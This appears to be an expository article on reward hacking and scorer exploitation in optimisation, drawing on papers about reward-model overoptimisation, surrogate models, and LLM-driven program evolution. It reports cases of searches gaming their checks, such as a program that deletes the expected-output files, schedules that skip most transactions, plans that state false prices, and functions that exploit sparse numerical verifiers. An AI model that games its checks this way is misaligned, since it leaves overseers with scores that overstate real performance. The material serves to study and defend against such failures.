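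If the search settles on a final state, every attribute that the score omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, lowering it slightly would free resources that could raise an attribute the score includes. The score would then go up, so the search hadn't finished. In the courier firm, the attributes are fuel saved and parcels delivered, and each delivery takes fuel. The score counts only fuel saved, so a completed search ends at plan D, with the van in the yard and no parcels delivered.

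Whether this is a disaster depends on how bad the floor is. With all 40 parcels undelivered, G is 100 minus 40 times the penalty for a missed parcel. At 20 litres per parcel, G is −700. At 1 litre per parcel, G would be 60, better than plan B's 48, and the firm should stop delivering. At 1.5 litres, G would equal that of the current route. The paper's main theorem generalises this. If the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes the total value below any given level. The theorem also needs a compactness condition, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

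The paper applies the model to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, a search that starts from this state ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

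The result depends heavily on the assumption that attributes compete. The constraint tightens whenever any attribute rises, so once there is no slack, more of one thing always means less of another. The firm could move from plan A to plan B without giving anything up because the current route wasted fuel, and the model allows for that kind of slack. But it excludes attributes that help each other. If a shorter route made drivers less tired, so that they delivered more parcels, saving fuel would protect deliveries for a while. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser reaches the best possible score, whereas a search too weak to get beyond plan B would do no harm.

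Two changes to the set-up give better outcomes. If the search can't change the attributes the score omits, every gain in the score is a real gain, provided the score values the other attributes as people do. People can also keep revising the score so that it covers whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement over short distances, as long as the search doesn't lower one attribute without raising another. Both remedies require somebody to know what the omitted attributes are, but the courier firm's managers never thought of undelivered parcels.

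### A rare exploit

Some scorers are accurate almost everywhere and have one bad flaw. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit with the top score. It wins whenever the search draws it at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n in n draws:

| Candidates drawn | Probability that an exploit wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 8,000 | over 99.9% |

The scorer and the exploit are the same in all these rows. The full run of 8,000 candidates would almost certainly end with an exploit, even though a pilot run of 100 would most likely end with a sound winner. A hand check of 100 random candidates would also miss the flaw nine times out of ten.

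The winner's average G starts to fall much earlier than the table might suggest. Suppose the scorer is exact for ordinary candidates, whose G follows a standard normal distribution, and the exploit has a G of −10. The winner's average G peaks at about 1.7 at around 35 draws, then falls to 1.3 by 100 draws and −5.1 by 1,000. At the peak, the exploit wins about 3% of runs, so a team that judged the search by its typical result would see steady improvement well past the best place to stop.

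The discrepancy ξ in this example has no heavy tail. An exploit can score just above the best candidate that doesn't exploit the score, in which case ξ never gets very large. The damage comes entirely from the dependence between ξ and G.

### Measuring selection pressure

KL divergence provides a common unit of selection pressure for comparing searches. For best-of-n search, which draws n candidates and keeps the best-scoring one, it measures how much the winner's distribution differs from that of a single random candidate.

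Describe each candidate by u, the share of all candidates that it would beat. For a random candidate, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1. A winner with a given u must have beaten n − 1 others, each with probability u, and any of the n candidates could be that winner, so its density is n × u^(n−1). Since the other density is 1, the divergence is the average logarithm of this expression over winners:

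KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u over winners)

The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, and the derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. The divergence is 1.40 for best-of-10, 5.91 for best-of-1,000 and 7.99 for best-of-8,000. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best, has a divergence of log(1/q), or 2.30 for the top tenth.

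The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same value for a good scorer and a terrible one. It measures how strongly the search has selected, but not how much of that selection raised G and how much raised ξ.

Selection pressure, measured here as KL divergence from what the search would produce without selection, grows slowly with the number of candidates in one round but can add up quickly over many rounds. Drawing 1,000 candidates and keeping the best gives 5.91 nats. Suppose a search instead spends the same 1,000 evaluations on 100 generations of 10, and each generation's winner becomes the parent of the next. Each generation adds 1.40 nats relative to what its parent would have produced without selection, so the total can reach 140. Best-of-n would need about 10^61 candidates to reach that total in a single round. The final candidate's true divergence may be lower, because different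 chains of parents can lead to the same candidate.

In the bell-curve example, if every generation offered as much variation as the first, 100 generations of 10 candidates would add about 109 points each to G and ξ, compared with 2.29 each for a single round of 1,000. Real searches run out of easy improvements long before that, but the gains in G and ξ need not run out at the same time. Once G stops improving, any further rise in the score has to come from ξ.

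Evolution strategies move a cloud of candidates instead of choosing a winner, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. For two round clouds of the same width, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The van's move from 80 to 75.1 km/h with σ = 5 gives a divergence of 0.48. This measure is misleading for large models. With the settings that Qiu and colleagues used on a seven-billion-parameter model, the simplest version of the analysis by Dailey and colleagues gives a divergence of 0.125 from the useful movement in one update and about 29 million from the sideways drift. Comparing the model's outputs before and after, as with GRPO, gives a more useful figure.

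### Lucky incumbents

Many scorers give a different number each time they evaluate the same candidate, because they use random traffic, a small sample of test questions or a model whose answers vary randomly. The random part of ξ changes at each evaluation. Scoring the winner again therefore removes the overstatement on average. In the bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 candidates scored 4.58, but its second score averages 2.29.

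Searches that keep an incumbent often don't score it again. Suppose random traffic affects the courier simulator, and plan B, with a true score of 48, happens to get 58. The search keeps that score, and every later plan has to beat it. If a new plan has a true score of 53 and also gets 53 in the simulator, the search rejects it. The recorded best score is then 10 points too high, and the firm misses a better plan.

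Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible mechanism lock-in. They give a formula for the expected overstatement when a search keeps the best of K candidates:

(1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores within a generation, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With the earlier figures, the formula gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54, or 1.09. It assumes that each decision uses fresh test questions.

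Accepting a change only if it seems to help makes the bias worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a change lowers the true score by one point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of about half a point in those cases. A loop that tested 100 such changes on fresh questions would accept about 16, for a total measured gain of roughly 8 points and a true loss of about 16. The assumption that most changes are harmful is plausible. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, and after the first rewrite only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current one.

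Re-scoring can improve the choice of winner as well as the estimate of its G. With the same bell curves as before, a search could use 1,000 evaluations to score 250 candidates four times each and average the results, instead of scoring 1,000 candidates once each. The winner's G would then be about 2.5 instead of 2.3, and its score would overstate G by 0.6 instead of 2.3.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. Hu and Tang's loops reused the same test questions across generations, which inflated their reported scores. With 16 questions, the reported gains from changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were 5.2 points too high, while the model for fresh questions predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points. The smaller overstatement is consistent with lock-in, since a lucky incumbent is harder to beat, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Scoring the starting and current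 instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Drawing new questions every generation didn't increase the real gain in the one setting Hu and Tang tried, which had only three runs.

Re-scoring averages out only the part of the error ξ that changes between evaluations. Plan C leaves three farms without their parcels in every simulator run, so its average over a thousand evaluations would still be 11 points above plan B's.

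## When the scorer is a trained model

A trained scorer usually makes the same error each time it scores the same candidate, and its errors follow a pattern. It is accurate for candidates similar to its training data, but a search for higher scores tends to produce candidates unlike that data.

Suppose the courier firm fits a straight line to its records to predict the fuel score from the van's speed. Its drivers have always kept between 70 and 90 km/h. Here G is the true fuel score, ignoring the parcels. It follows a curve with its best point at 60 km/h, but within the recorded range the line is never wrong by more than 1.3 points.

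| Speed (km/h) | M (the line) | G | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 31.3 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 39.3 | 40 | −0.7 |
| 70 | 47.3 | 46 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 55.3 | 48 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 71.3 | 40 | 31.3 |
| 20 | 87.3 | 16 | 71.3 |

With the earlier settings (N = 4, σ = 5, α = 5), an evolution strategy would lower the speed by about 4 km/h per generation and reach the best speed after five. After ten generations, G would be back where it started and the score would be 32 points higher. The search needs no gradient because the slowest of any few nearby speeds always scores highest.

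A model may underrate candidates outside its training data as easily as it overrates them, but a search stays away from the underrated ones. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, add that in problems with many dimensions the valid designs often occupy a thin region, so an optimiser that leaves it may end up with designs that don't work at all. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that strong optimisation of language models likewise leads to kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that superficial features dominate the scores of these outputs.

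### Gold models

To measure the effect, researchers need to know G, which for written answers means collecting many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They defined G as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked G with the gold model.

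They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two curves to the gain in G:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Both curves rise, peak and fall, but they differ in how far past the peak the gain reaches zero. For best-of-n, this happens at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If G peaked at 1,000 answers, the gain would reach zero at about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the d of the peak. Because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700.

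Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they remained reliable under more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its G peaked at almost the same distance. If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, G would never have fallen, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful.

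The gold and proxy models were both GPT-3 models, so any mistakes they shared would not show up as a difference between their scores. Comparing the two also can't show where human raters misjudge what they want. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding for models that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which theirs could not. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisers, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The constants in their curves therefore can't predict where an evolution strategy would peak.

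*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic.

### Population search against trained scorers

No one appears to have published a comparable experiment in which an evolution strategy tunes a language model against a learned reward model while a gold model tracks G. The nearest recent evidence comes from image generation. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a model that turns random noise into a picture, so the choice of noise determines the picture. They generated many pictures and kept those that a trained image classifier scored highest for the requested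 category.

This raised a standard measure of how recognisable the pictures are, but the pictures also became more alike, and with enough candidates their variety collapsed. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. They attribute it partly to unrestricted random search, and propose drawing N candidates close to the current noise, moving to the best one and repeating. This is a simple population search. On this task, a search that used the classifier's gradient needed more computation but did not do significantly better.

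The collapse has a different cause from the van's slowdown. Each classifier scores one picture at a time, so the score doesn't measure variety, even for familiar pictures. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) compared several trained scorers by letting each pick the best of 195 pictures, and found that the winner's faults depend on the scorer. A scorer trained on beauty may pick a picture that misses details of the request, while one trained to match pictures with text may pick an uglier picture that follows it closely.

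### Surrogates and false optima

Engineers met the problem long before reward models existed. A wind-tunnel test or a detailed flow simulation takes too long or costs too much to run on every candidate, so they fit a surrogate model to past results and run an evolutionary search on that. In 2002, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff reported experiments in which an evolution strategy converged to the wrong place when its surrogate had false optima, peaks that the true objective doesn't have. This is direct evidence that an evolution strategy can go wrong on a trained scorer, though the problems were far smaller than those involving language models.

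The problem is harder in offline model-based optimisation, because nobody can make new measurements during the search. Designers of proteins or aircraft, for example, may have only a fixed set of past designs and their measured values. Three remedies from this field change either the scorer or the search.

**Conservative objective models.** Trabucco and colleagues train the surrogate to give lower values where the optimiser is likely to go. Starting from designs in the data, they take 50 steps uphill on the current surrogate and collect the end points. Training then minimises

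½ × (mean squared error on the data) + w × (mean M at the end points − mean M on the data)

The first term keeps the model accurate. The second lowers the surrogate's scores at the collected points and raises them on the data, so that they don't become too low everywhere. As the surrogate changes, the procedure collects new end points. If w is too small, the surrogate still overrates the end points, and if it is too large, the optimiser never leaves the data. Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on the difference between the two means and adjust w during training to meet it.

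On the van's straight line, the uphill steps would lead from 70 km/h towards 50, and training would bend the line downwards over that range. This would stop the slide to 20 km/h, but it could hide the real improvement at 60, which is also outside the data.

The method gave the best result on four of seven tasks, which included protein sequences and robot shapes, and on average scored 1.16 times as high as the best earlier method. Under several assumptions, the theory guarantees only that the surrogate doesn't overrate designs near the data. It also matters that the final search takes the same kind and number of steps as the training did. A population search can reach different designs, so its users would probably have to run that same search on the surrogate to find the points whose scores training should lower.

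**Robust model adaptation.** A tiny change to a neural network's input can also produce a large change in its output. An optimiser can exploit this to raise the predicted score without improving the design. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) tries to prevent this. In its first stage, it adds random noise to the training designs and, at each step, fits the surrogate under the small change to its weights that hurts its accuracy most. This favours a model whose predictions stay stable.

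The second stage happens during the search. Before each step, the method slightly adjusts the surrogate's weights to make the surrogate flatter around the current design, with a penalty for changing its prediction there. It then uses the adjusted surrogate to take the step. Smoothing removes spikes, but the van's line has no spikes and still slopes the wrong way below 60 km/h.

RoMA came first on four of six tasks and second on the other two. Its average was 1.705 on a normalised scale, against 1.687 for the runner-up, a lead of about 1%. These results are for the best of 128 proposed designs, as judged by the true objective. A team that could build only one design wouldn't know which of the 128 to choose.

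**Source-critic regularisation.** Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, leave the surrogate alone and restrict the search. They train a second network, the critic, to give high values to designs from the data and low values to designs that the search produces. A new design should then look at least as typical as the average design in the data. The search maximises

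M(x) − λ × (average critic value on the data − critic value of x)

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary search, and with a very large λ it only imitates old designs. The method updates λ during the search, choosing from 200 settings between those extremes, and occasionally retrains the critic.

In principle, any optimiser can use the combined score, including a population method. However, choosing λ automatically requires the gradients of both the surrogate and the critic, and therefore access to the scorer's internals. Combined with Bayesian optimisation, which models past evaluations to decide what to try next, the method had an average rank of 3.8 across tasks when it could submit one design, ahead of 5.5 for the next method. With 128 designs, the ranks were 3.0 and 4.6. An average rank of 3.8 still means that two or three other methods beat it on a typical task.

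Yao and colleagues object that much of the field tests its methods with more true measurements than real users could obtain. Results across papers are also hard to combine, because each paper reports that its own method performs best. The results are good evidence that restraining the search helps when the data are fixed, but weak evidence for choosing one restraint over another.

### Paying for true measurements

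If it is practical to measure G for only some candidates, the search can use those measurements to correct the scorer as it runs. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff called this evolution control. The search measures G either for some of the candidates in every generation or for whole generations at intervals, then refits the scorer to the results. They adjusted how often G was measured according to the scorer's estimated accuracy.

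Measuring the highest-rated candidates makes sense because the search is about to act on their scores, but measuring only these leaves the model untested wherever it underrates candidates. An estimate of uncertainty helps here. It is added to the predicted score when choosing what to measure, and subtracted when choosing what to adopt without measuring. Suppose the surrogate predicts 55 ± 2 for one delivery plan and 52 ± 8 for another. The second is the better one to measure, since it might be worth 60. If the firm has to adopt a plan without measuring it, the first is safer, since its pessimistic value is 53 instead of 44.

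For reward models, the equivalent is to collect new human judgements on the current model's answers, refit the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gain in G rises by b × d × log k. Taken literally, this multiplies the highest attainable gain by k. The result assumes that a and b stay constant and that the stages add up, and Gao and colleagues said that both assumptions needed testing.

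Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran such a test over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the judgements, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning to optimise a language model with 410 million parameters. In the first round, G fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, G stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, however, and some overoptimisation always remained.

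Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the language model from its original weights in each round was most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, it didn't recover from earlier overoptimisation. Their rounds were long enough for G to fall within a round, so the result doesn't rule out gains from shorter rounds.

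Pooling old and new data helps only if the model is flexible enough to fit both. If the courier firm measured speeds from 50 to 70 km/h, a line refitted to those results alone would be flat, and the search would stop near 60. A line fitted to the pooled data, from 50 to 90 km/h, would still give slower driving a higher score, by 0.4 points per km/h.

The timing of changes to the scorer can also matter. *EvoRS* (2026) revised a reward system repeatedly during training, then ran the training again with the final version fixed from the start. The second run did worse, by 5.1 points on a role-playing benchmark and by 0.7 on another measure. A scorer built around the faults of late candidates may guide early ones poorly. But Wang and colleagues warn that when a scorer is refitted, it and the model it trains can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

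### Ensembles and shared blind spots

A less demanding way to estimate uncertainty is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree. The search can then use the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, or the lowest score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents such ensembles as a practical defence against reward-model overoptimisation.

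Ensembles of scorers work only where the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose the courier firm fits five lines to different samples of its records, and the slopes come out between −0.75 and −0.85 points per km/h. At 20 km/h their predictions run from about 84 to 90, but the true value is 16, so even the lowest prediction is 68 points too high. All five make the same mistake because none has data below 70 km/h, and a straight line fitted above that speed doesn't capture the bend below it.

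Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limitation in reward models in 2023. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and reduced it more when the members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in the last stage. Some exploits survived because every member made the same error. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, however, using either the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the data. Ma and colleagues also report good results from combining different image scorers, a case where an ensemble would probably help most.

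### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a learned score misleads the search. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort the errors by their effect on policy gradient, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes GRPO. In their simplest setting, the tendency to produce an output grows at a rate equal to

(its current probability) × (its score − the average score)

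An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the starting average, because training then makes the output less likely anyway. The exception is an output that is really the best one. An error is also harmless if the output is very improbable at the start, because the first factor is tiny.

Some scoring errors even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has probability 0.001, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has probability 0.1, and every other answer is worth −1. The average is about −0.82, so training strengthens the tendency to give the mediocre answer 89 times as fast as the tendency to give the best one. It can concentrate on the mediocre answer and stay there for a very long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and training moves directly towards it.

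The proofs assume a simple model, exact gradients and a single question, but experiments with real language models gave similar results. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier, giving half marks for meeting one could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach both. In some cases the opposite happened. They then used their theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Their measure usually predicted this better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with the outcome stayed below 0.4.

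The argument only partly applies to evolution strategies. If the perturbed models sample their answers and σ is small, the average update nearly follows the policy gradient, so it should also drift towards a probable but mediocre answer. A long stall is less certain. The stall happens because the gradient almost vanishes, but standardising the scores magnifies the small differences that remain between candidates.

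The exemption for improbable outputs also changes. In the runs by Qiu and colleagues, each perturbed model gave only its most probable output, so an overrated answer matters only if some member of the population produces it. The original model may never produce an answer that it ranks a close second, but many perturbed copies may. The exemption does not hold at all for searches that keep the single best candidate, because an improbable exploit needs to turn up only once. These inferences from how the methods work still need to be tested experimentally.

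### Majority votes

A language model can also supply its own score. Several copies answer the same question, the most common answer counts as correct, and each copy earns a point for agreeing with it. M is then agreement and G is correctness. M tracks G as long as the most common answer is usually right, but any population that always agrees gets the highest possible M, even if it answers 7 to every question.

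The scorer's errors here also change as the search proceeds. If 9 of 16 copies make the same mistake and 5 answer correctly, the 9 get the point. The update makes the mistake more common, so the next vote is likely to support it more strongly. There is no fixed training data to correct the scorer.

In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) used such votes to train four models on questions with no answers provided. Their method, ESRL, collects votes from randomly perturbed copies of the model but updates the model with gradients, so it is only partly an evolution strategy. They compared it with an ordinary evolution strategy. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine.

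| Model | Before training (%) | Ordinary ES (%) | ESRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.1 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 52.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.1 | 30.8 | 38.3 |

The ordinary evolution strategy lowered accuracy in three of the four models. Most of these changes are small. The largest single fall for Qwen3-8B, from 13.3% to 3.3% on a mathematics competition, is a difference of three problems out of 30. The results also don't show whether accuracy fell because the vote was misleading or because the search failed to raise agreement.

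ESRL's gains show that votes can be a useful score. The method discards questions on which the copies all agree or no two agree, and it penalises the model for moving far from its original outputs. But in a longer run with Qwen3-0.6B and two questions per update, accuracy on a mathematics test rose to about 45% and then fell to 27% while training on mathematics continued. With 20 questions per update, it rose smoothly but reached only about 10%. Hao and colleagues explain that small batches let rare useful votes have a large effect early on, and that wrong votes dominate once the useful ones run out. The researchers could not have located the peak from the votes alone; they needed the correct answers.

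## When the scorer is a rule somebody wrote

A written rule measures what it checks exactly and leaves out everything else. The courier firm's scorer calculates the fuel correctly for every plan but doesn't count undelivered parcels. A search can run for a long time before this omission matters, because reordering the stops keeps all 40 parcels in the plan. The first plan that drops a few remote stops then saves more fuel than any reordering could.

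The straight line fitted to the van's speeds went wrong gradually, by a few more points each generation. Exploiting a written rule more often makes the score jump suddenly, because one edit to a program can remove most of the work the program was supposed to do.

### Early cases

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers. The tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained the same numbers as the input, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

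In another GenProg experiment, the scorer compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and the scorer gave full marks whenever the files were missing. The deletion also gave the other programs in the population perfect scores, so reading one of those programs would not have explained its score. The scorer should have treated a missing file as a failure, and the candidates should not have had permission to delete the files.

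In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and programs scored better if they caused less mechanical stress. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, which the scorer counted as no stress. The rule scored the right quantity, but nothing checked that the calculation had stayed within range.

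Fixing one flaw in a scoring rule can introduce another. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved into a long pole with a heavy top, which fell over and swung its foot into the air, for a score nearly ten times as high. Neither rule checked that the creature had left the ground.

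Lehman and colleagues report that changing the scorer or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases. But they chose their stories from 90 submissions because the results were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often written scorers fail.

### A scheduler that skipped the work

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, provide such counts. They ran three systems for LLM-driven program evolution (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 separate runs per system and task and 200 proposed programs per run. In one task, a program has to put transactions in an order that lets them all finish as early as possible. It receives three workloads of 100 transactions each, and its score is

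1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time needed to finish. These were the best programs from each system:

| System | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. The scorer's validity check tested only whether the returned list was a proper reordering of the transactions in that list, not whether it included all 100, so a list with a single transaction passed automatically.

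OpenEvolve's winning program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which raised its score 13% above that of the best legitimate program. This exploit is harder to spot than one that scores more than four times the previous best, because a 13% improvement looks like a good result.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit. A researcher who had done just one of these runs would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, compared with about 15% for three runs and about 44% for ten. Researchers in this field usually report one run and sometimes up to three, so most of them would have seen no sign of the flaw.

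Those two runs also distort the averages. AdaEvolve's 40 runs had an average best score of 4,766, ahead of EvoX with 4,255 and OpenEvolve with 4,229. If both exploits scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, which would put it last. Oved and colleagues also found that AdaEvolve did best on this task with only 40 proposals per run and that further proposals were wasted. The exploit probably explains this too, because once a run had found it, no program without the exploit could score higher.

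### How copies filled the archive

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, reran the logged programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got its score. Such programs multiply because any edit that leaves the omission in place also keeps the score. The best program that didn't exploit the scorer could rank no higher than 70th in that run, so the model was unlikely to be asked to improve it.

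The follow-up compared evolution with independent sampling, in which the same language model writes 8,000 programs from the task description alone. AdaEvolve's best score on the scheduling task was 5.06 times that of sampling. Oved and colleagues then went through each run in order, re-executed every program that would have become the incumbent, and accepted it only if it scheduled all 300 transactions. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. They applied the same rule to the sampled programs. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, so almost all of its apparent advantage had come from the exploit. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

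These runs used gpt-5-mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction, and AdaEvolve beat sampling by 25%. The exploit may depend on which model writes the programs, although the difference between three cases in 120 runs and none in 118 could easily be chance. The 25% gain also shows that search can be worth running on this task even when it doesn't use the exploit.

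### Plans that state their own price

The Cloudcast task asks for the cheapest way to send data to several destinations over a cloud network. Its simulator takes the prices of the network links from the submitted plan instead of from the network it was given. If a plan understates those prices, the simulator can calculate a fraction of the true cost even though the plan delivers all the data.

A coverage check doesn't catch this exploit, because all the data arrives. Re-executing the program doesn't catch it either, because the simulator repeats the mistake. Oved and colleagues found it only by comparing the prices in the plans with those of the real network. One such plan was the best that EvoX produced on this task, and removing it reduced EvoX's advantage over sampling from 8% to 5%.

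The next table shows, for all five tasks, how many runs ended with a winner that failed a direct check.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with such a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | no data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | false prices | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (serving requests to a language model) | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
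| Packing circles in a square | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The PRISM exploits were the most common but did the least harm, because the log recorded the share of requests served and the researchers excluded these programs before comparing scores. The scorers for the two geometric tasks check the finished object, for example by testing that every point lies inside the triangle. The same three systems and language model were used on all five tasks, so the differences between rows must come from the tasks and their scorers. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often exploits occur in general. The last row shows that a large gain need not be an exploit, since evolution beat sampling by 23 to 28% there.

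### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

Mathematical problems seem to be the safest case because the goal has an exact definition, but a computer often has to approximate that definition. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments. One source was verifiers that checked only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere.

Suppose a scorer measures the area under a curve between 0 and 1 and checks that the curve never goes below zero. It evaluates the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The curve cos(20πx) equals 1 at each of these points, so the scorer reports an area of 1 and no negative values. But the curve falls to −1 between each pair of points, and its total area is zero. A denser grid rules out this curve, but a faster oscillation can produce the same error on any fixed grid.

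Something similar happened in the first problem the team tried, which asks for a function that stays as similar as possible to shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method to get an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they retried the problem, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and steps of fixed width. Restricting the candidates this way closes the loophole without refining the estimate, because a finite sum gives the exact integral of a step function.

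Rounding is another weakness, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits and a search can find candidates for which the lost digits matter. For a problem about where a function and its Fourier transform change sign, the team compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. A related problem on packing spheres required fractions and extra precision. A third problem was to place points in the plane without forming certain convex polygons. Three points almost on a line could make the test unreliable, so the scorer gave minus infinity to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points forming too small a triangle.

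The most careful scorer was for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the scorer calculated the size of the largest object that could follow it. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of intersections, so for the final claim the team divided the object into small cells, moved it in very small steps and counted only cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the object's volume at 1.84 but claim only 1.81 as proven, which is larger than their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier designs.

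A scorer of this kind can err only by underestimating G. If M is never higher than G, a high score guarantees that G is at least as high. The search may reject good candidates whose scores are too low, but no candidate can win through numerical error.

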